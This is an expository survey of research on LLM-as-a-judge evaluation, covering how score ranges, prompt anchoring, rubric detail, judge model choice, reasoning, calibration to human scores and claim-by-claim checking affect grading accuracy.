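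The range of a scale can affect scores even when its levels have no descriptions. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the responses and instructions fixed and changed only the range. The prompt asked for one number between a minimum and a maximum, and the researchers converted every score to a 0-to-100 scale. They tried 13 ranges, including the common 0 to 5 and unusual ones such as 0.74 to 1.48. In the main test, GPT-5-mini graded its own answers, and 14.2% of its scores differed from its 0-to-5 score by more than 10 points on the 0-to-100 scale.

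The effect depended more on where the range ended than on how wide it was. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. It seems to have used the round number as its top mark, although 7.0 on that scale converts to only 80 out of 100. On a scale from 0 to 5, where the maximum is a round number, it gave full marks in 78.9% of cases.

Grades also differ between ordinary scales, not just unlikely ones such as 6.2 to 7.2. GPT-5-mini's average on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 97.4 on the 0-to-5 scale and 93.3 on both 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, after conversion to a 100-point scale. The choice of scale affected grades more on tasks that call for judgment than on tasks with a checkable answer, and it affected some models far more than others. Between the 0-to-5 and 0.74-to-1.48 scales, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's grades moved by more than 10 points, compared with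 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

Including negative numbers in a scale also affects scores. On WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, GPT-5-mini averaged 84.5 when the scale ran from 0 to 10 and 91.4 when it ran from −5 to 5, although both scales have eleven whole-number levels. The survey research paper *Rating Scales: Numeric Values May Change the Meaning of Scale Labels* (1991) described a similar effect in people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that judges' toxicity ratings were more often biased on a scale from −3 to 3 than on one from 1 to 7.

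Kim and colleagues found that the best remedy was to define the endpoints, which helped more than listing every permitted score. They told the judge to give the maximum to a perfect answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one and something in between to a partly correct one. On maths problems with the 6.2-to-7.2 scale, this cut the share of grades that were more than 10 points away from the 0-to-5 grade from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because a judge can recognise a fully correct solution in maths, but "perfect" is still vague for an open-ended request.

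These results support the idea that undefined numbers cause errors, but they don't show what full descriptions would add, because Kim and colleagues never gave the judges any. The choice of range also matters less for rankings. Eight models kept the same order with all six ranges on both benchmarks where the researchers checked.

The scale also affects how closely LLM judges agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one side scores consistently higher. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. But 0 to 10 was best for chatbot replies from MT-Bench, and 0 to 100 was best for judging how similar two sentences are. The students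 changed scales too, so some of the difference may come from changes in their scoring.

A longer scale reduces ties. When Girrbach and colleagues moved Llama 70B from a five-point scale to a ten-point one, the share of tied pairs fell from 42.5% to 27.1%. Most of the broken ties went to the response GPT-4 had preferred, but the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order also rose, from 7.4% to 11.7%.

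### Order, labels and the reference answer's score

Li, Dou and colleagues tested five judges, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen3, keeping the level descriptions but changing how the prompt presented them. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BIGGEN-Bench from 0.569 to 0.585. Replacing the digits with Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.569 to 0.575 but lowered that of the small Qwen3 8B from 0.509 to 0.480.

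The paper recommends unconventional formats such as descending order or letter grades. The evidence is weak, since most gains are small and a format that helps one model can hurt another. Even a random order of levels, which the paper advises against, gave GPT-4o its highest correlation on BIGGEN-Bench (0.596). Anyone who wants to use such a format should test it on their own judge first.

The score attached to a reference answer had a larger and more regular effect. Li, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write reference answers to fit the descriptions of scores 1 to 4, then showed the judges one reference at a time with its score. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to score responses close to the reference's score. A reference with a score of 5 did not have this effect and generally produced the best agreement with people. It even corrected DeepSeek-V3's tendency to give more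 than half of all responses a 5.

### Earlier scores left in the prompt

A score anchor is different from anchoring bias, in which seeing a number pulls a person's later estimate toward it. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) uses "anchor" in a third sense, to mean a model whose responses serve as the fixed comparison for all the others.

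Anchoring bias matters for LLM judges because many systems revise a text until it scores high enough, and the previous score can remain in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

- **No history.** The prompt contained the task, the text and the rubric.
- **Revision.** The prompt also described the text as a revision.
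- **Earlier score.** The prompt described the text as a revision and added an attempt number and a random earlier score below 4, the threshold for acceptance.

The earlier score carried no information about the text, yet seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only 0.03. The share of texts Claude accepted also fell by 22 percentage points.

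The size of the earlier score may matter less than its presence. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when given an earlier score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference. The score can't be assumed to explain the whole drop, because the third prompt also added the attempt number.

Changing the judge's instructions did not reliably reduce the influence of earlier scores. On one summary, seeing an earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's own score by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with a warning to ignore earlier scores, and by 0.63 when the judge had to reason step by step. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories. A wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% with the ordinary prompt, but with the warning its accuracy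 was 74.4%. The simplest safeguard is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

### Judges that apply the same levels differently

Describing every level doesn't guarantee that LLM judges will use the scale as people do. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared ratings from 33 judge set-ups with those of workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The nine-point scale described every level. A 1 meant the response needed complete rework, a 6 meant it needed minor edits, and a 7 meant it was minimally sufficient without edits. Scores of 7 or more counted as acceptable.

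The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses. The judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly every response the same score. Most judges were too harsh, with a median of 1.18 points below the workers. All the judges did better than chance at telling which of two responses workers preferred, so their errors were mainly in where they placed responses on the scale.

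The anchors may be part of the problem. They describe how much editing a response needs, but a judge can't tell from the text where "minor" edits end and "moderate" ones begin. The judge also has to consider how a manager would view the response, which means guessing the manager's standards. The human ratings are uncertain too, because only one worker rated each response.

More guidance did move one judge closer to the workers. With worked examples and several responses to compare, the small model Qwen3.5 9B accepted 36.0% of responses. Adding a rubric to the prompt raised this to 52.9%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap with the workers' rate. The model's accuracy at ordering pairs fell slightly, from 63.4% to 61.5%.

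## The case that wording is not enough

An LLM judge can interpret a rubric correctly and still give the wrong score. Suppose a reply to the kettle customer mentions the returns label but doesn't explain where to print it. Under the shop's first prompt, a fault that would change what the customer does earns 0 for completeness, and a lesser fault earns 1. The judge identifies the omission but predicts that the customer will find the label, so it gives 1. The shop's staff give 0 because they know that many customers get stuck here. The judge has no information about which faults the staff consider serious enough for a 0. Showing it replies that the staff have already graded might correct this more reliably than adding another sentence to the rubric.

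A judge may also be unable to perform a check that the rubric requires. If a model can't follow a proof, rewording the question about the proof's validity won't help much. Researchers who think wording is not enough therefore expect human scores or a better model to help more than further rewriting of the rubric.

### Rubrics that added little

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave judges increasingly detailed instructions. A generic prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. A second prompt added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". A full rubric also defined the criterion and described all five scores. The judges graded texts from eight datasets on 34 criteria, without reference answers, and the researchers compared the average of 20 scores per text with human ratings.

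| Judge | Generic prompt, correlation with people | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, almost all the benefit came from naming the criterion. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that strong models already interpret terms such as "fluency" much as people do. Yamauchi and colleagues later found a larger benefit from criteria, but their criteria were written for each question, so a judge could not have inferred them from a familiar word.

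The researchers also measured each text's perplexity without giving the model any instructions. Perplexity is low when a model can predict the text well. On criteria about the quality of the writing, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. For such criteria, a judge's agreement with people may come more from its training than from the rubric.

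Some gains were larger than the averages suggest. The full rubric raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one set of short stories, and from 0.349 to 0.392 on a set of reasoning problems. Judges needed the descriptions most for unusual criteria, such as how surprising a story is. But for judging whether a solution was logically correct, the judge's ability mattered more than the descriptions. GPT-4 Turbo reached a correlation of 0.68, and Llama 3 70B only 0.34. All the judges except GPT-4 mostly gave high scores, even to incorrect solutions.

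### Changing the prompt or changing the model

Vaugrante and Hagendorff directly compared the effects of prompts and models, using ten recent models that reason before they reply. For each of two tasks, rating the sentiment of sentences and rating their toxicity, they combined the models with three prompts and four numerical scales, making 120 judge designs. For marking answers correct or incorrect, they combined the models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 designs.

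The minimal prompt for marking answers contained little more than the task. The short one added instructions and four examples. The long one added marking principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts, and the paper's error totals and leniency rates give these counts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
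| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Leniency is measured as a share of all errors, so it also falls when a judge wrongly fails more good answers. This explains much of the 28.9-point drop. The long prompt removed about a quarter of the false passes but tripled the false failures. One of its rules was to fail an answer for a critical reasoning error, even if the final result looked plausible, so some of the extra failures may come from judges correctly following a stricter standard than the one used to label the answers.

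Leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a difference of 56.1 points. This difference is between the two most extreme of ten models, while the figure for prompts is an average over all models. In a fairer comparison, switching only the model changed leniency by 23.2 points on average, and switching only the prompt changed it by 18.1.

The 47 answers on which the designs disagreed most are better evidence that the model matters more. The researchers decided the correct labels for these answers by hand, so the labels don't depend on agreement among judges. Accuracy on these answers rose from 61.8% with the minimal prompt to 66.3% with the long one. Across models, it ranged from 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81.4% for gpt-oss 120b. Gemini may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them, but the other models still ranged from 59.8% to 81.4%.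 The most accurate judge was an open model from 2025, so the newest model is not always the best choice.

The same wording also affects models differently. The long prompt lowered gpt-oss 120b's leniency from 64.0% to 13.8%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's stayed at about 97%.

In the rating tasks, Vaugrante and Hagendorff again name the model as the largest source of variance, though the evidence is less clear. Changing the model switched a judge's bias between too high and too low in 83% of comparisons, while changing the prompt did so in about 40%. But on toxicity, changing the model and changing the prompt each moved the average rating by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and changing the numerical scale moved it by 0.19.

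When models have opposite biases, averaging their scores can cancel part of the bias. Averaging three judges built on different models cut the average bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. This requires no human scores, but it triples the number of calls and can't remove an error that all three models share.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge may also do better if it reasons before giving its verdict. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested this with three small Qwen 3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The judges had to pick the better of two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark with four categories. The researchers showed each pair in both orders. These are the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters:

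| Set-up | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Seven labelled examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| Reasoning switched on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% |

On average, reasoning helped about twice as much as a rubric, and it helped most on tasks where the judge had to work something out. Reasoning used about 1.8 times as much computation as the plain prompt, compared with eight times for the seven examples.

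But the rubric was better than reasoning for safety. Jayarao and colleagues' safety rubrics define a correct refusal and penalise both hedging and refusing a harmless request. A model can't work out a particular policy by reasoning more if nobody has told it the policy. The comparison tests rubrics and reasoning separately, so it doesn't show how well they would work together.

The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on both hard chat and safety with either a rubric or reasoning. Guessing would have scored 50%, so better instructions alone could not make it a useful judge.

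Vaugrante and Hagendorff, by contrast, found that more reasoning didn't raise accuracy. But their judges reasoned at both settings and had the correct answer to compare with. Reasoning probably matters most when the judge must solve the problem itself. Teams that already use a strong reasoning model can't count on a further ten-point gain.

### Fitting a checklist to human scores

Hong and colleagues' system, RULERS, combines a more precise rubric with calibration and works with a frozen judge. Their largest test uses ASAP 2.0, a collection of argumentative student essays that humans scored from 1 to 6.

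First, a language model converts the rubric into a fixed bundle:

B = (T, C, S, E, h)

T is a list of traits, C is a checklist, S contains the score anchors and E contains the rules for evidence. The last item, h, is a hash, a short code calculated from the bundle that changes if anyone edits the bundle. For ASAP 2.0, the bundle has 20 checklist items under four traits: position, evidence, organisation and language. RULERS uses the same bundle for every essay, so the judge doesn't derive new criteria from the original rubric each time.

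The judge then scores each item 0 if the feature is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. It must supply evidence, usually a quotation from a numbered sentence. For example, it gave one essay full marks for stating a clear position and quoted "I think that you should defineatly join". A program checks that the quoted words appear in that sentence. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the mark. For qualities such as overall flow, the judge can give a short diagnosis with supporting passages instead.

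The marks for each trait become a fraction of the maximum:

μₖ = Σdⱼ / (2 × |Cₖ|)

Here dⱼ is the mark for item j, and |Cₖ| is the number of items under trait k. If five items get 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the fraction is 6/10. On a scale from 1 to 6, this becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

The last step fits these trait scores to human scores on 200 labelled examples. It also uses other inputs, including the length of the essay and the judge's confidence. Together they form a list φ(x) for each essay x, from which a regression predicts a provisional score:

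z(x) = Ridge(Std(ψ₂(φ(x))))

The function ψ₂ extends the inputs with their squares and products, so that the effect of one input can depend on another. Std puts them all on a comparable scale. Ridge regression then finds weights that predict the human scores, keeping them small to avoid fitting chance patterns in the 200 examples.

RULERS converts the provisional score to the human scale by matching percentiles:

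ŷ = Round[F_Y⁻¹(F_Z(z(x)))]

F_Z gives the share of calibration essays with a provisional score no higher than this essay's. F_Y⁻¹ gives the human score at the same point in the ranking. If an essay scores higher than 70% of the calibration essays, it receives the human score 70% of the way up. The essay with the quotation had trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3.5. Its final score was 4, the same as the human score.

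Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other methods. One asks for a direct overall score, and another scores each trait separately. AutoScore picks out the relevant parts of the text before scoring it, and CheckEval is the checklist method that Lee and colleagues developed. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa on 7,421 essays from ASAP 2.0:

| Judge | Direct score | Separate traits | AutoScore | CheckEval | RULERS |
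|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.458 | 0.557 | 0.465 | 0.463 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o | 0.443 | 0.494 | 0.391 | 0.447 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.197 | 0.423 | 0.355 | 0.317 | 0.683 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.480 | 0.494 | 0.459 | 0.380 | 0.718 |

With RULERS, the weakest judge came close to the strongest. Across four datasets and four judges, RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of 16 comparisons. CheckEval beat it in the other two, which used the Llama judges on SummHF, a set of summaries with human ratings. RULERS scored 0.206 against CheckEval's 0.259 with the 8B model and 0.445 against 0.461 with the 70B, though the second difference is within the margin of error. Unlike RULERS, the four other methods didn't use human scores for calibration in these comparisons, so the table alone doesn't show whether RULERS did better because of its checklist or its calibration.

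### How much of the gain is calibration

To find out, Hong and colleagues applied the same calibration to the other methods' final scores. With GPT-4o mini and 200 labelled examples, the direct score improved on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS | Share of the gain from calibration alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (student essays) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 | 33% |
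| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 | 36% |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 54% |
| WebNLG (text generated from data) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 | 56% |

Calibration alone therefore accounts for a third to just over half of the gain over a direct score. But on ASAP 2.0, it lowered the agreement of the separate-traits method from 0.557 to 0.496.

The rest of the gain may not come from the checklist and the quotations. Calibration of the direct score used only that score, while RULERS could also use several trait scores, the judge's confidence and essay length. If human raters tended to give longer essays higher scores, the regression could use length to predict their scores even if the judge was no better at assessing the writing. Giving the calibrated direct score the same extra inputs would make the comparison fairer.

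Hong and colleagues also removed parts of RULERS one at a time. On ASAP 2.0 with GPT-4o mini, agreement fell from 0.708 to 0.677 without the locked rubric, to 0.683 without the evidence and to 0.657 without percentile matching. Each drop is smaller than the standard error of the reduced version's result, so these figures don't establish which part matters most. Even the version without percentile matching keeps the regression fitted to human scores, so none of the three shows how RULERS would perform without labels.

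More inputs also require more labelled examples. On SummHF with 50 labels, RULERS reached 0.281, while the calibrated direct score reached 0.362. RULERS scored higher than the calibrated direct score at 150 labels. A team with only a few dozen human scores may do better with a simple correction to an overall score.

### A common scale without human labels

Researchers can also calibrate a judge's scores against the judge's own answers to a shared set of questions. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to grade how relevant documents are to search queries. An LLM judge can rank the documents for one query fairly precisely, but a score of 2 on one query may not indicate the same relevance as a 2 on another.

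The judge first compares documents in groups of ten. A Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into scores, with the probability that the judge prefers document i to document k given by

P(i over k) = σ(θᵢ − θₖ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores θ. Adding 5 to every score for a query would not change the probabilities, so the scores can't be compared across queries.

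The judge also answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, and these are the same for every query. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, treats the documents as students and the criteria as exam questions. The probability that a document with score θ passes criterion c is

P(pass) = σ(γ_c × (θ − β_c))

Here β_c is the criterion's difficulty, and γ_c measures how sharply it separates weaker documents from stronger ones. The table gives the fitted difficulties on one collection, and the chance that a document with a score of 0 passes each criterion:

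| Criterion | Difficulty | Chance of passing at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is related to the query | −2.57 | 95% |
| The document has specific, useful information | −2.00 | 89% |
| It discusses the particular thing the query names | −0.25 | 56% |
| It directly answers the main question | 0.71 | 31% |
| It treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 5% |

Finally, the method shifts and stretches the scores for each query j so that they best fit the judge's answers to the five questions:

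θ̃ = τⱼθ + αⱼ

The stretch τⱼ is always positive, so the order of documents within a query stays the same.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the result against 7,080 grades from 46 people. They compared the average score for each query with the average human grade, and the rank correlation rose from 0.538 before calibration to 0.795 after it. They did not use the human grades in the fitting. But they deliberately asked the human graders questions that resembled the judge's criteria, which may have made agreement easier.

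The method depends on the rubric having both easy and hard criteria. Schmidt and colleagues tried 15 other versions of the rubric, and a clear difference between two search systems was reversed only when the rubric ignored the query or when all its criteria fell at one end of the scale. The exact wording seems to have mattered less than the range of difficulty. Counting the criteria each document passed distinguished about as many pairs of search systems as using the statistical model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a good set of small checks.

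A common scale can still be wrong. If the judge is equally lenient on every query, the model estimates that the criteria are easier and does not correct the leniency. Only human grades would reveal the error. The method also takes more than 200 model calls per query, and Schmidt and colleagues have tested it on search documents, not chatbot replies.

### What calibration can't repair

Those who favour better rubrics can reply that calibration has drawbacks too. RULERS used 200 human scores for each dataset. Hong and colleagues expect that a substantially different subject or scoring convention may require a new bundle and new calibration, as a model update can. The human scores must also be consistent, or the regression will fit the raters' mistakes.

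Calibration also can't recover information that the judge never recorded. If two replies have the same inputs to the calibration, φ(x) = φ(y), every mapping must give them the same score. Suppose the shop's checklist covers whether a reply gives a deadline, but not whether the deadline is right. One reply gives the correct 30 days and an otherwise identical one gives 60, so both receive the same marks. Calibration could lower both scores if staff often fail replies with these marks, but it couldn't identify the wrong reply. Adding "The deadline is 30 days" to the checklist would give the two replies different marks without any labelled examples.

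Even when the checklist includes the right question, a judge may answer it wrongly, and calibration can't reliably identify the wrong answers. A stronger model or retraining might correct them. Retraining can also reduce interference between criteria, but the judge would no longer be frozen.

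## Whether claim-by-claim checking beats an overall score

Claim-by-claim checking can also miss what a reply leaves out. Suppose a customer asks how to return a kettle, and the shop's assistant replies only, "Post it back within 30 days." A judge that lists the claims in this reply finds one, and the shop's policy supports it. The list doesn't show that the reply left out the returns label and the receipt.

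Zhang compared claim-by-claim checking with an overall verdict, giving judges about equally detailed instructions for both. Claim-by-claim checking did worse when the answer had to be complete, unless the judge listed the claims in the reference rather than in the answer.

### Four designs and three sets of questions

In every design, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the answer to grade, which Zhang calls the candidate. In a single call, it returns one of three verdicts: supported, partially supported or unsupported. The designs differ in what the judge lists before deciding:

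| Design | What the prompt tells the judge to do |
|---|---|
| Candidate-side | List the claims in the candidate and check each one against the reference. |
| Holistic | Consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together, without listing claims. |
| Reference-side | List the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covers each one. |
| Bidirectional | Make both lists and both kinds of check. |

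Zhang took 200 questions from each of three public datasets and paired each question with two candidates, which makes 400 answers per dataset. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference, with the label "supported". The other candidate varied:

| Dataset | Kind of question | The other candidate | Its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | A wrong answer, usually the misconception | Unsupported |
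| ASQA | Ambiguous questions, with references that cover several readings | Short answers to the first half of the readings | Partially supported |
| QAMPARI | Questions with many correct answers | The first half of the list of answers | Partially supported |

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite judged with all four designs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged only with the candidate-side and holistic designs.

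### Results on incomplete and false answers

The designs differed most on ASQA:

| Judge | Candidate-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77.75% | 85.00% | 97.50% | 90.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50% | 72.00% | 93.25% | 80.25% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00% | 69.75% | 86.75% | 75.50% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50% | 81.00% | – | – |

The holistic design was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than candidate-side checking for every judge. Reference-side checking was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the holistic design. With candidate-side checking, GPT-4.1 and Gemini did little better than the 50% a judge would score by calling every answer supported.

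The designs differed almost entirely on the incomplete answers, because every design accepted almost all the exact copies. GPT-4.1 flagged 16% of the incomplete answers with candidate-side checking, 46.5% with the holistic prompt and 87% with reference-side checking. The gap between candidate-side checking and the holistic prompt was smallest for Opus 4.6, so stronger models may detect more omissions without a list.

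Reference-side checking used 28 to 29% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, than the holistic design. Candidate-side checking also used more tokens, and on ASQA it was less accurate than the holistic design. Making both lists used 71 to 74% more tokens than the holistic design but worked less well than listing only the reference's claims. Opus recognised 80% of the incomplete answers with both lists and 95% with the reference's claims alone.

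On QAMPARI, the holistic design scored at least 99.25% with every judge, perhaps because half a list is easy to recognise as incomplete. Candidate-side checking scored between 92.75% and 97.5%. Reference-side checking matched the holistic design but used 63 to 69% more tokens, so there was little reason to use it.

Candidate-side checking did better on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference. It was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than the holistic design, though the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini and Sonnet. For example, one question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, while the candidate answer is that you have to drive on the right. Opus correctly labeled the candidate answer unsupported with candidate-side checking, but partially supported with the holistic prompt.

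Zhang hypothesizes that listing the candidate's claims helps a judge find contradictions but not omissions. For example, an ASQA question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began only in October 1928. The candidate gives only the 1923 date. That claim matches the reference, and Opus called the answer supported when it listed the candidate's claims. When it listed the reference's claims, it also had to check for the arch's start date, and it called the answer partially supported.

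### Wording, output fields and length

The designs differ in more than which text the judge splits. For example, the holistic prompt mentions completeness, while the main candidate-side prompt does not. Zhang therefore wrote two more versions of each prompt and tested them on 50 ASQA answers. One candidate-side version asked for "factual accuracy and completeness", but Opus still scored 78%, the same as with the original. It scored 88 to 94% with the three holistic versions.

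This doesn't rule out wording as a cause. The steps in the revised candidate-side prompt still limit the judge to checking what the candidate asserts, and none of the prompts explains the difference between "supported" and "partially supported". A score anchor could state that an answer with any omission is at most partially supported. Zhang didn't test whether such an anchor would help a candidate-side judge.

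The output fields may explain more of the gap than the wording does. In the holistic design, the judge fills in a field called "unsupported or missing points". In the candidate-side design, it fills in lists of claims. Zhang tried the holistic rubric with the candidate-side field names on the same 50 answers:

| Judge | Candidate-side | Holistic rubric with candidate-side fields | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|
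| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 62% | 72% |

Zhang concludes that the output format doesn't explain why candidate-side checking does worse, because matching the fields doesn't close the gap. But the holistic judge lost most of its lead when the fields changed, even though its prompt still mentioned completeness. Part of its advantage may therefore come from having an obvious place to write down what is missing. The test is small, however, and the drop is four answers for Opus and five for GPT-4.1.

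Output length doesn't seem to matter. Zhang capped it at 128, 256 and 512 tokens, and the holistic judge did better each time. With Opus, candidate-side checking scored 76% at all three caps.

### Labels made by cutting answers in half

Many of the answers that Zhang labelled as partial would satisfy an ordinary reader. The 1923 date answers the question about the bridge. For the QAMPARI question "What was something that Saipa manufactured?", the candidate answer names two of the Iranian carmaker's models. One would have been enough, but Zhang labelled the answer "partially supported" because the reference lists five.

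Zhang checked how much this matters by labelling 60 of the answers by hand, judging whether each was factually correct. These labels differed from the constructed ones on nine answers, all incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered fully supported. One gave the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US constitution, as the question asked, but omitted the date on which Congress passed it. The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were right by the constructed labels and then by Zhang's own:

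| Judge | Candidate-side | Holistic | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 53, then 54 | 55, then 52 | 59, then 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49, then 54 | 50, then 53 | 56, then 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 48, then 55 | 50, then 53 | 55, then 52 |

The order reversed for every judge. Reference-side checking went from best to worst because it marked answers down for leaving out details that Zhang considered unnecessary. A design can therefore look best or worst on the same verdicts, depending on whether the label requires completeness. The reversal doesn't show which design people would generally agree with, because candidate-side checking leads the holistic design by only one or two answers, and the labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts.

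Zhang also tried answers that nobody had cut from a reference. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answered 50 ASQA questions. The full answers got the label "supported", and a program cut each one down to make a "partially supported" version. Out of 200 verdicts, the number that matched these labels was:

| Judge | Candidate-side | Holistic | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 88 | 95 | 97 |
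| GPT-4.1 | 76 | 113 | 98 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 103 | 123 | 112 |

The holistic design again beat candidate-side checking, but these labels are too unreliable to support a firm conclusion. The program failed to shorten 25 of the 100 answers, so their "partial" versions were the full answers with an extra full stop. Some full answers probably didn't cover everything in the reference either. A judge that called every answer supported would have matched 100 labels, a higher score than five of the nine results in the table. Reference-side checking accepted only 19 to 36% of the full answers, and without reliable labels one can't tell how many of the rest were incomplete and how many the judge treated too strictly.

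### Missing facts in clinical notes

Better evidence on omissions comes from medicine. Doctors increasingly use software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, and omitting an allergy from a note can matter as much as inventing one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of notes from consultation transcripts. One note in each pair was complete, and the other either lacked one fact or contained one that the researchers had added or altered.

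They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The figures below all come from the same 495 pairs:

| Method | Missing fact | Added or altered fact |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight judges that assess the whole note at once | 0.634 | 0.939 |
| List the transcript's facts, then look for each one in the note | 0.795 | 0.661 |
| One call, with an instruction to list the transcript's facts first and room to reason | 0.670 | 0.978 |

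The best overall judge was told to check completeness, so a missing instruction can't explain the result. Listing the transcript's facts, a form of reference-side checking, made missing facts easier to detect but false ones harder, because a judge that only looks for the patient's real allergies can easily miss an invented one.

Fox and colleagues also separated the effect of the list from the effect of checking each item. On a smaller set of pairs, a judge that gave one overall score reached 0.570 on missing facts. Showing it a list of the transcript's facts raised this to 0.634, and asking for a separate "present" or "absent" verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. This supports checking each item separately, since the list helped much more when the judge had to decide on every fact.

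The extra computation that separate verdicts require does not seem to fully explain the improvement. The overall judge reached only 0.699 even when the researchers gave it both the list and a large budget for reasoning.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no complete version to compare it with. The best overall judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Checking the listed facts, and flagging a note only if a critical one was absent, caught 24.6% of the omissions with 2.7% false alarms. The single call that began with a list caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms, so it still missed more than 60% of the flawed notes.

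The comparison may favour fact lists, because Fox and colleagues also used lists of the transcript's facts to build the flawed notes. To address this, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the overall judge and the fact-checking method disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which. The physician sided with the fact-checking method every time. But the physician was one of the paper's authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

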